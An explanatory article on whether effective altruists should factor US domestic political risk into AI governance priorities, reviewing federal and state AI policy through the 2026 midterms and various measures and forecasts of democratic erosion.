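# Should effective altruists weigh domestic political risk when setting priorities in AI governance?

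## What does it mean to weigh domestic political risk in AI governance?

Domestic political risk is the chance that political change inside a country alters the dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) or the value of work to reduce them. The change can be for the better, because an election may rule out one plan and make another possible. Anyone who works on AI policy considers politics to some extent. Effective altruists have debated on and off since about 2020 how much further people in the field should go.

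Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Over 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities, according to the movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*. Some members work on global poverty, some on farmed animals and some on AI. AI governance is work on the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use advanced AI, as opposed to technical research on the systems themselves.

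Effective altruists who care who governs the United States usually have the rest of the world in mind as well, since the US government may have an unusual say in how AI turns out for everyone. The movement's usual advice is to focus abroad, where help tends to go much further. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that someone on the US poverty line is still about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people. But the same guide ranks the risks from advanced AI highest of all, including people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power.

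Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, where the federal government can regulate them directly. The government also uses the country's central role in developing AI chips to restrict China's access to the best chips and the technology for making them, according to *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a November 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a group that tries to improve the decisions of powerful institutions, has twice asked its network of experts which institutions matter most in the world. The US federal government came first both times, and in the 2024 round nearly half the respondents put the President, Congress or both in their top five. This is only loose support for a claim about AI, because EIP surveyed its own contacts and asked about institutions in general.

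Individual careers also depend on Washington. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* urges a significant number of people to build expertise in the field, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that many of the jobs are partisan, so a person's options depend on which party holds power.

### How effective altruists compare problems

The usual test has three factors: importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how far extra effort helps) and neglectedness (how little others already do). Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. In that version the factors multiply:

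good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The units in the middle cancel, which leaves what a donor wants to know, the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar increases a tiny field's funding by a large percentage and a crowded field's by almost nothing. A problem can do well on two of the factors and still be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health. Only a tiny number of research institutes work on preventing its causes, but many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

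Politics fits this test awkwardly. The stakes in US politics are huge, but a huge number of people already work on it. Its score also depends heavily on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours cautions that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a cause look more or less pressing by redefining it. "Protecting American democracy" and "keeping AI safety out of party conflict" are both political problems, but they would get very different neglectedness scores. 80,000 Hours would ideally also count spillovers, the benefits that progress on one problem brings to another. So someone who cares only about AI can still value fair elections to the extent that they change how AI goes.

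### Three political risks

People who talk about "political risk" often run together things that can happen separately.

Policy reversal means that a new government or majority undoes or replaces its predecessor's AI policy by lawful means. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 established the US AI Safety Institute and required companies to report on their training methods and security measures. Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024) reported that Donald Trump planned to dismantle the order as soon as he took office, and he revoked it in January 2025. Whether or not the decision was wise, it was lawful, since a president may cancel a predecessor's orders, and Trump had announced it in advance and won the election.

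Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of fair elections, courts, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Georgia is a small and arguable example. After the 2020 election the state's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused to overturn Trump's defeat there, and the following spring Georgia passed a bill that took away some of his office's powers. Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors concerned about American democracy, called the bill clear retribution in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Mike Berkowitz on keeping the U.S. a liberal democratic country* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). He thought the next person who tried to overturn a result might get much further.

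The motive is Berkowitz's interpretation. The case is useful because the bill went through a legislature in the ordinary way, so lawfulness alone cannot distinguish erosion from policy reversal. A reversal changes the AI rules but leaves voters able to elect someone to change them back, while erosion weakens the ability of voters, courts and legislators to undo any change.

Issue polarisation happens when a position on an issue becomes a mark of belonging to one party. This could happen to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* cites the example of Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who has described safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as a "woke" plan to control speech. Just after the 2024 election, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's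 *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that many Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cultural cause. He put much of the blame on the Biden administration for mixing AI risk with racial bias, the environment and nearly everything else it cared about. Whoever started it, an issue can polarise without a change of government and while elections and courts are working well.

Work that helps with one of these risks may do nothing for another. A group worried about policy reversal can look for rules that both parties would keep, but such rules won't restore the powers of a state election official. A donor's defense of election officials won't persuade a hostile senator that a testing standard has nothing to do with censorship. It could even confirm his suspicion if the defenders all come from one party and also speak for AI safety.

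### Three ways of weighing them

The mildest response is to adjust an AI plan to political forecasts. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, for example, recommends projects where AI safety overlaps with Republican priorities, such as closer monitoring of chip supply chains and better cybersecurity at AI companies, and describes treaties devoted purely to AI safety as unlikely to succeed under Trump. Readers can follow this advice regardless of how they voted. But a safety group that presents everything as national security might make an arms race with China slightly more likely. EIP's worst case for AI under the new administration included such a race, with heavy government investment in military uses of the technology.

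A bigger step is to move money and people from AI governance to protecting democracy. This work need not favour a party. Berkowitz's priorities were new voting methods, local journalism and less hatred between partisans, and he insisted on a coalition from both left and right so that democracy would not become another polarised issue.

Taking sides in elections is different again. It means supporting or opposing a candidate or party through endorsements, donations or campaigning. Someone who donates to AI-minded candidates in both parties is still taking sides in each race. "Nonpartisan" here means taking positions on policy without supporting or opposing any party or candidate, so splitting donations evenly between parties is not nonpartisan.

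A group can let a political forecast decide what it works on without moving money out of AI governance or helping a candidate. Suppose a small policy group must choose between two projects. Detailed advice to a federal agency would do 10 units of good if the next administration wants it, and none otherwise. A testing standard that companies can adopt on their own would do 6 units either way. If the group puts the chance of a receptive administration at 70 per cent, the advice is worth 7 units on average, so the group should choose it. If the forecast falls to 50 per cent, the advice is worth 5, and the group should switch to the standard.

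The group would need to believe more to justify moving resources or taking sides. Moving resources makes sense only if the next dollar or recruit would do more good defending democracy than working on AI, which depends on tractability and neglectedness as well as how serious the threat to democracy is. To take sides, the group must think that one candidate or party is better by a wide enough margin, that the group's help could change the result, and that the gain outweighs the damage from looking partisan. A person can doubt all of these claims and still switch to the testing standard. It is harder to defend the position of someone who thinks election results matter enough for AI to spend money on them, but plans AI work as if the results made no difference.

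The judgements that the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published in December 2024 come close to the modest position. EIP scored the coming administration on several themes, from 1 for its worst case to 9 for its best. AI got a 6, while democracy and the rule of law got "4/10 and dropping". Yet EIP had moderate-to-high confidence that influencing AI policy was a top opportunity, and only weak-to-moderate confidence that protecting democratic norms would be an important objective. It was more pessimistic about democracy but more hesitant to recommend working on it, partly because it thought it was too early to tell which battles over norms were worth fighting. The scores are opinions and rest on no formal model, but they show that EIP judged the size of a danger separately from the case for working on it.

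Even adjusting the plan requires forecasts reliable enough to act on, because a group that rebuilt its programme after every opinion poll would finish very little.

### How the debate developed

80,000 Hours listed "safeguarding liberal democracy" as a potential highest priority in June 2020. The entry, in a post by Arden Koehler, did not mention AI. Koehler wrote that political scientists, politicians and others already put a great deal of effort into the problem, and that 80,000 Hours was not sure how to improve on their work.

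The Berkowitz interview followed on 20 April 2021, three and a half months after a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol. Berkowitz worried about a "subtle chipping away", in which elections continue but become less fair and power collects in the executive branch, but he did not expect a 20th-century dictatorship. On the EA Forum, *A few criticisms of Mike Berkowitz's performance on 80k* faulted him for being vague about what decides whether a coup succeeds, such as organisation and coalitions, and for never mentioning that the median voter in most Republican primaries was pro-Trump.

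*Safeguarding liberal democracy*, on the EA Forum, recorded that the 2020 rating was still in place in June 2022. That same year, a Forum member drafted an entry for Open Philanthropy's competition for new cause ideas. The author published an extended version, *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), only in July 2024, within about a day of the attempt to assassinate Trump. It argues that authoritarian rule or civil conflict in the United States could be the biggest setback for work on AI, pandemics, climate and war between great powers. The author was "very confident" that effective altruists underrated this risk, but had very low confidence in most of the proposed remedies. The author also worried that the movement would care about the subject until election day and then forget it after the inauguration in January 2025.

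Trump's victory in November 2024 brought a burst of posts that took different approaches. "Averting autocracy in the United States of America" appeared on the EA Forum on 20 November, the same month as a post that advised AI safety projects to find common ground with Republicans. In April 2025, another member asked for effective donation opportunities to safeguard US democracy. A post about why anti-fascism was not a bigger topic at effective altruism conferences had appeared by March 2026. The EA Forum listing shows that it received 167 points from voters, against 38 for the autocracy post. Votes on one website are thin evidence of what a movement thinks, but they suggest that the subject had not gone away.

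80,000 Hours now rates the problem "Sometimes recommended". *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, the current version of its entry, says that readers might do even more good by working on one of the top priorities. It also includes a passage, absent in 2020, on why American democracy might matter for AI, which it presents as speculative. It keeps, almost word for word, the earlier admission about not knowing how to improve on existing efforts.

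There are three main camps. Advocates of more political engagement want effective altruists to put money and people into elections, defending democracy, or both. Strict nonpartisans want AI governance groups to argue about policy and keep away from parties and candidates. Others think that critics exaggerate the danger from the current US government. Ball made a narrow version of that case in 2024, arguing that, Trump's other policies aside, Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. These views do not always match how worried people are. A strict nonpartisan may avoid party politics precisely because they think the threat to American democracy is grave.

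## How much has US AI policy depended on who holds power?

An election forecast helps someone plan AI work only if elections change AI policy. The US presidency has changed hands once since the federal government began setting rules for advanced AI, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The new president ended the main federal rules almost at once, but the government kept testing AI models. By mid-2026 his administration, which had promised light-touch regulation, was deciding whether one company could offer its newest models to the public.

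### Federal policy under Biden and Trump

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, ending its requirement that AI companies report to the government. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal what they called a "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

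The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlasted the order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the new version would be "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

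Then in September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026). The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming barely changed the description of its work. A NIST presentation (2025) described the office as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST's current CAISSI page has nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI".

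Testing also continued. In 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff evaluate models before their public release. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which officials renegotiated to fit America's AI Action Plan, the White House's AI programme of July 2025. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remain unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can examine dangerous abilities directly.

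The number of evaluations doesn't show what happens after a bad result, and the improvements sought under the agreements are voluntary. The office has also struggled to keep its leaders. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department to work under White House staff. The move could bring the testers closer to decisions or make them less independent.

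The bigger change in Trump's approach came in June 2026. He signed an order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw public access to some of its newest systems. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of advanced AI. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It's hard to know how much safety concerns motivated the restrictions, since Financial Express links them to a dispute that also involved the Pentagon.

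In September, the White House and leading AI companies reached a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Congress wrote none of these measures, so a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### The attempts to override state laws

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. In 2025 a large budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At most one Republican therefore voted to keep the moratorium.

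The vote makes Republicans look more united against preemption than they were. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Trump signed an executive order against such laws on 11 December, the Republican senator Ted Cruz stood beside him (photograph in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

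The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

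Critics doubt that any of this can override a state law without Congress. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed each move. He argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The administration can still sue states and withhold some grants, and a state may back down before a judge rules.

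Meanwhile, proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws became more limited. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted in June 2026, with preemption lasting three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general law, protections for minors and rules for people who deploy or use AI. Republicans controlled both chambers as the proposals went from a ten-year ban to this bill, so a change of majority can't explain the shift.

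### What the states did

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Democrats govern all three states, but Texas also has a binding AI law, which it passed under a Republican government.

Utah came close to passing a law much like California's. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee with no votes against. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died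 in the Senate.

Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 in a June primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary can't show that voters rewarded him for his AI bill, but the White House's opposition clearly didn't end his political career. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

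Colorado, by contrast, weakened its AI law under a Democratic governor. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state AI law, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado's politicians could have had their own reasons.

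### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December 2026, and Republicans 173. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. In the Senate, Democrats hold 56 seats and Republicans 44.

Earlier reports gave lower House totals because several races went to recounts. For example, CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reported 258 Democratic seats. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reported that the 260th seat came on 3 December, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed a Democratic win by 317 votes. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reported that no party has won a House majority this large since 1990.

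Analysts disagree about how far this was a vote about AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues otherwise, citing an October poll in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres their most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven issues.

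The polls asked different questions, and a voter can care about AI without ranking it first. CNA attributes the Democratic wave mainly to the cost of living and the war against Iran. If so, control over AI law shifted largely for reasons that had little to do with AI, and anyone forecasting AI policy also has to forecast the economy.

### What the new majority can do

When Democrats take over in January 2027, they will, without needing Republican votes, control the committees, the hearing calendar and the agenda, and be able to issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five leading AI developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The law firm WilmerHale expects questions about chip exports and how staff changes have affected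 CAISI's capacity and independence.

The majority can also block a preemption statute by refusing to pass it. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that has led on AI, has opposed a broad federal override. But winning Congress alone wouldn't let Democrats disband the Justice Department's task force or make the Federal Trade Commission abandon its theory. Those efforts can continue until Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless the courts stop them.

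Writing new law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block a final vote. After that the president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and the Louisiana seats stay Republican, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
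| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that Democrats all vote together. House leaders can lose 42 of their members and still pass a bill, but in the Senate the party needs another Republican vote for every Democrat who defects. The National Law Review predicts disagreement within the party over AI licensing, liability and taxes, and over whether to give AI firms federal charters like those of banks.

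The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought it would be easy enough to find four Republican senators to back it after such a defeat, particularly as the AI industry's election groups had done badly, and that Trump might sign it.

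The National Law Review is more doubtful, saying that comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach without a major AI incident and that narrower measures on children's safety and chip exports have the best odds. The Cato Institute also expects federal debate to stall and states to fill the gap. Hashim has the Senate arithmetic right, but his forecast requires nearly all the Democrats, four Republicans and the president to agree on the same bill. A narrow law looks more likely than a sweeping one.

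### Where Republican votes could come from

Some Republicans were working for AI rules before the election gave them a reason to. Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat while his party controlled the House. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana championed a measure to give American companies access to advanced chips before any went to China, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied against it in 2025 with White House support. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill from Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy against using AI to impersonate people for fraud.

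These politicians want different things. A senator who would ban chip sales to China may have no interest in mandatory safety audits, so not all of them should be counted towards the four votes. A bill's sponsors could still find Republican partners on some subjects if they are willing to bargain.

Some signs since the election suggest that bargaining is becoming less likely. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal rules a floor, overriding only state laws that protect people less. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in the November roundup by Lau and colleagues. The new version would probably please more Democrats, but it could lose the support of Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the bill that had the clearest bipartisan start.

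House members from both parties have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

The outgoing Congress has got further on chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the Republican senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to put three bills on China's access to AI chips and chip-making equipment into the annual defence bill. The three bills aren't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

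Trump also signed a bipartisan law on 3 December to speed up permits for energy projects. Under it, federal regulators will require new data centres to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. This suggests Trump is willing to sign a law that has Democratic sponsors and puts a duty on the AI industry. But he had strongly supported this one, as Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes, and it makes data centres easier to build, so it is weak evidence that he would sign a bill on mandatory safety testing.

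### How much of this was party?

Which party held power made the most difference to what the federal government requires of AI companies and how it treats state AI laws. Biden required developers to report to the government, and Trump cancelled that requirement. Trump's Justice Department has challenged a state AI law in court, while the incoming Democratic leaders of Congress mostly want to leave such laws alone. Trahan's rewrite came 16 days after the election, before the new majority took office.

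Other parts of US AI policy hardly changed. NIST still houses the testing office, which still relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Neither president has signed a comprehensive AI law, and the states have written most of the binding safety rules.

Several policies changed while the same party stayed in charge, and chip exports are the best example. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to records released by Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman. Then in the autumn a scandal broke over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence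 asset. According to the November roundup, the scandal strengthened a push in both parties for tighter controls. Congress had dropped Banks's measure in 2025, but a year later, with Republicans still in the majority, it was preparing to pass tougher ones.

Public opinion probably mattered too, although its effect is harder to determine. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. AP describes the electricity rule for data centres as a way to address public concern, and the White House presented the whole law as a response to worries about affordability.

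It's tempting to compare AI policy under Biden with AI policy under Trump and call the difference the effect of party. But what anyone can observe is a sum:

change in policy = effect of the new party in power + effect of everything else that changed

A single change of president can't separate the effect of who holds power from the effect of other changes over the same period. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems became much more capable, new incidents occurred, and voters heard much more about data centres. Trump is also an unusual Republican, so some of what looks like a difference between the parties may be specific to him.

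Comparing policy before and after a change of president is most reliable over a short period, when little else has changed. AI barely changed in the month when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and he had promised to revoke it, so the change of president almost certainly caused the revocation. A comparison between 2024 and late 2026 is much less reliable. Trump himself moved from a light touch to export controls, which shows that something other than party was pushing towards more oversight. If the same pressure would have pushed a Democratic president further still, comparing 2024 with late 2026 would make the parties look more alike than they are.

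Comparing states at the same moment holds the technology constant. But California, unlike Utah, is home to several leading AI companies, and the White House directly pressured Utah's Republican leaders. Such comparisons make a party effect plausible but don't show how large it is.

### What effective altruists expected in 2024

Before the 2024 election, some effective altruists argued that Trump would be better for the long-term future, including on AI. They argued in part that the United States should build advanced AI before hostile countries did. They also thought Trump was less beholden to donors and his own party than Kamala Harris, would hire and fire more effectively, and was less likely to start a war. Their opponents replied that Biden's order had already done some good on AI safety, that Trump had promised to repeal it, and that nobody had seen a better replacement from his side.

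The opponents correctly predicted the repeal, which was easy to foresee because it was in the platform. Their prediction about the replacement held for more than a year. The voluntary review of June 2026 is less demanding for developers than the duty to report was, but the controls on Anthropic went further than anything Biden's order required. Neither the opponents nor most of Trump's supporters, who expected him to cut regulation, had predicted that.

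The case for Trump has held up worse on China. Approving chip sales to Chinese companies is hard to reconcile with trying to win a race against China. Trump did act independently of his party on chips, as his supporters had said he would, but he sided with Nvidia against Republicans such as Banks. The director of the government's AI testing office lasted three months. By the midterms, the United States was at war with Iran.

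Predictions from just after the election were somewhat more accurate. The November 2024 advice to look for common ground with Republicans on chip supply chains and cybersecurity worked well for Congress, where the chip bills have Republican support, but poorly for the White House, which was soon approving exports. The evidence is mixed for Dean Ball's view that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. The testing office kept its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, which fits his argument that Republicans would care about security once the issue was free of progressive causes. But the White House fought Fiefia's bill, and by the end of 2026 the toughest proposals in Congress, such as Cantwell's call for independent audits before release, were coming from Democrats.

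The hardest claim to check is how Harris would have governed AI. Skeptics pointed out that as vice president she had answered talk of existential risk with examples of present harm, such as an elderly patient losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Others thought she was choosing examples that would win support for regulation. A Harris administration might have kept Biden's reporting rules and built on them, or it might have let catastrophic risks become a lower priority than other concerns, and no record could show which.

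## How likely is serious democratic erosion in the United States?

Democratic erosion would make AI policy harder for voters to change. Its likelihood depends heavily on what counts as serious erosion. In October 2025, forecasts of bad outcomes for American democracy ranged from 3 to 48 per cent, largely because the questions described very different events.

### What the measures count

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, covers 179 countries. Its country experts score several hundred indicators, such as how far the government censors the media. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator. V-Dem combines dozens of these indicators into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy index relies heavily on how elections work. The Liberal Democracy index also covers limits on the executive, the rule of law and individual liberties.

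V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year drop. V-Dem's likely range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but even the top of that range is well below 0.75. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

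The electoral score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem scores elections only in the years they happen, so the 2025 figure still uses its assessment of the 2024 vote. V-Dem found damage mainly to civil liberties, free expression and checks on the president.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the average rating was 67 in November 2024, fell to 53 by April 2025 and recovered to 60 in July 2026. Experts had recently rated Mexico at 60, Poland at 63 and Canada at 88.

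The group also wrote the 39 questions in the US Democracy Threat Index, which opened in December 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each question covers a specific event in two periods, 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. One is whether a federal court will hold part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still on the list for 2025–2026 had happened, including the contempt finding.

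The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index rises when forecasters assign higher probabilities to threats to democracy. Its expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 per cent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 per cent, according to a post of the same name on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post describes the index's values for 2023–2024 as unreliable because Bright Line Watch chose the questions in 2025, knowing what had already happened. For example, one question counts payments into a cryptocurrency linked to the president as a possible bribe, a method that only Republicans had used so far.

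Pew Research Center (2026) reports two more ratings, from the research group Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU).

| Measure | Scale | 2024 | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy | 0–1 | 0.75 | 0.57 (2025) |
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy | 0–1 | 0.84 | 0.74 (2025) |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 0–100 | 67 | 60 (July 2026) |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 | 81 (2025) |
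| EIU | 0–10 | 7.85 | 7.65 (2025) |

All five measures fell, but by very different amounts. In 2025 the US score fell by 18 per cent of the full scale on V-Dem's liberal index, 3 per cent on Freedom House's index and 2 per cent on the EIU's. The scales aren't interchangeable, so V-Dem's drop can't be treated as the agreed size of the damage.

### Are the experts too partisan?

Democrats outnumber Republicans by about 8.5 to 1 among the political scientists Bright Line Watch draws on, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a post on the EA Forum. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* objects that ratings like these depend on the opinions of left-leaning scholars.

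Bright Line Watch also surveys the public, which helps show how much the imbalance could matter. In 2024, Democrats rated US democracy at 62 and Republicans at 56. By February and March 2026, Democrats had dropped to 45 and Republicans had risen to 64. If experts differed by party exactly as the public does, the averages would be:

| Panel | 2024 | Early 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 Democrats per Republican | 61 | 47 | 14 |
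| Equal numbers | 59 | 54.5 | 4.5 |

A lopsided panel could therefore report a fall three times as large as a balanced panel would, even if everyone answered honestly. The actual expert rating fell 10 points over roughly the same period.

But the experts' answers differ from those of ordinary Democrats. In July 2026 the experts rated US democracy 10 points higher than Democrats in the public did, and slightly higher than Republicans did. They were also more likely to think elections were free of pervasive fraud: 81 per cent thought so, against 62 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans. The partisan imbalance among the experts probably exaggerates the fall in their ratings, but it can't explain events such as the contempt ruling.

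Bright Line Watch found that the experts' past forecasts of bad events were too pessimistic, and it now publishes a version of their forecasts that corrects for this.

### What the EA Forum posts found

*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) collected nine forecasts on 8 October 2025. The post on markets and democratic decline revisited them on 5 March 2026, but gave different October values for four of them. A commenter spotted the largest error. The October figures and quoted wording below come from the first post.

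| Question | Site | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The US won't be a democracy by 2030" | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| "Trump in power beyond 2028" | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| "Trump wins election in 2028" | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |
| "Will Trump seriously attempt a 3rd term in 2028?" | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| Will Trump "attempt to run for a third term in 2028 or 2032?" (if he won in 2024) | Manifold | 25% | 20% |
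| If Trump wins, will the US "still be a liberal democracy at the end of his term?" (by V-Dem's measure) | Manifold | 61% | 40% |
| "Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?" | Manifold | 48% | 23% |
| "Civil War before 2031" | Metaculus | 4% | 3% |
| "Will there be a civil war in the United States before 2030?" | Manifold | 13% | 8% |

Some of these titles are misleading. The first question depends on whether The Economist will stop classifying the United States as a democracy. The Metaculus civil war question requires at least 500 combat deaths within six months, and deaths count only after a president has invoked the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home.

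The expert rating fell by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025, before anyone had collected the first set of forecasts. The March post mistakenly placed this fall in the period when, it argued, markets had barely moved. Between September 2025 and early 2026, the expert rating rose from 54 to 57 and six of the nine forecasts became less alarming, so experts and forecasters mostly moved in the same direction.

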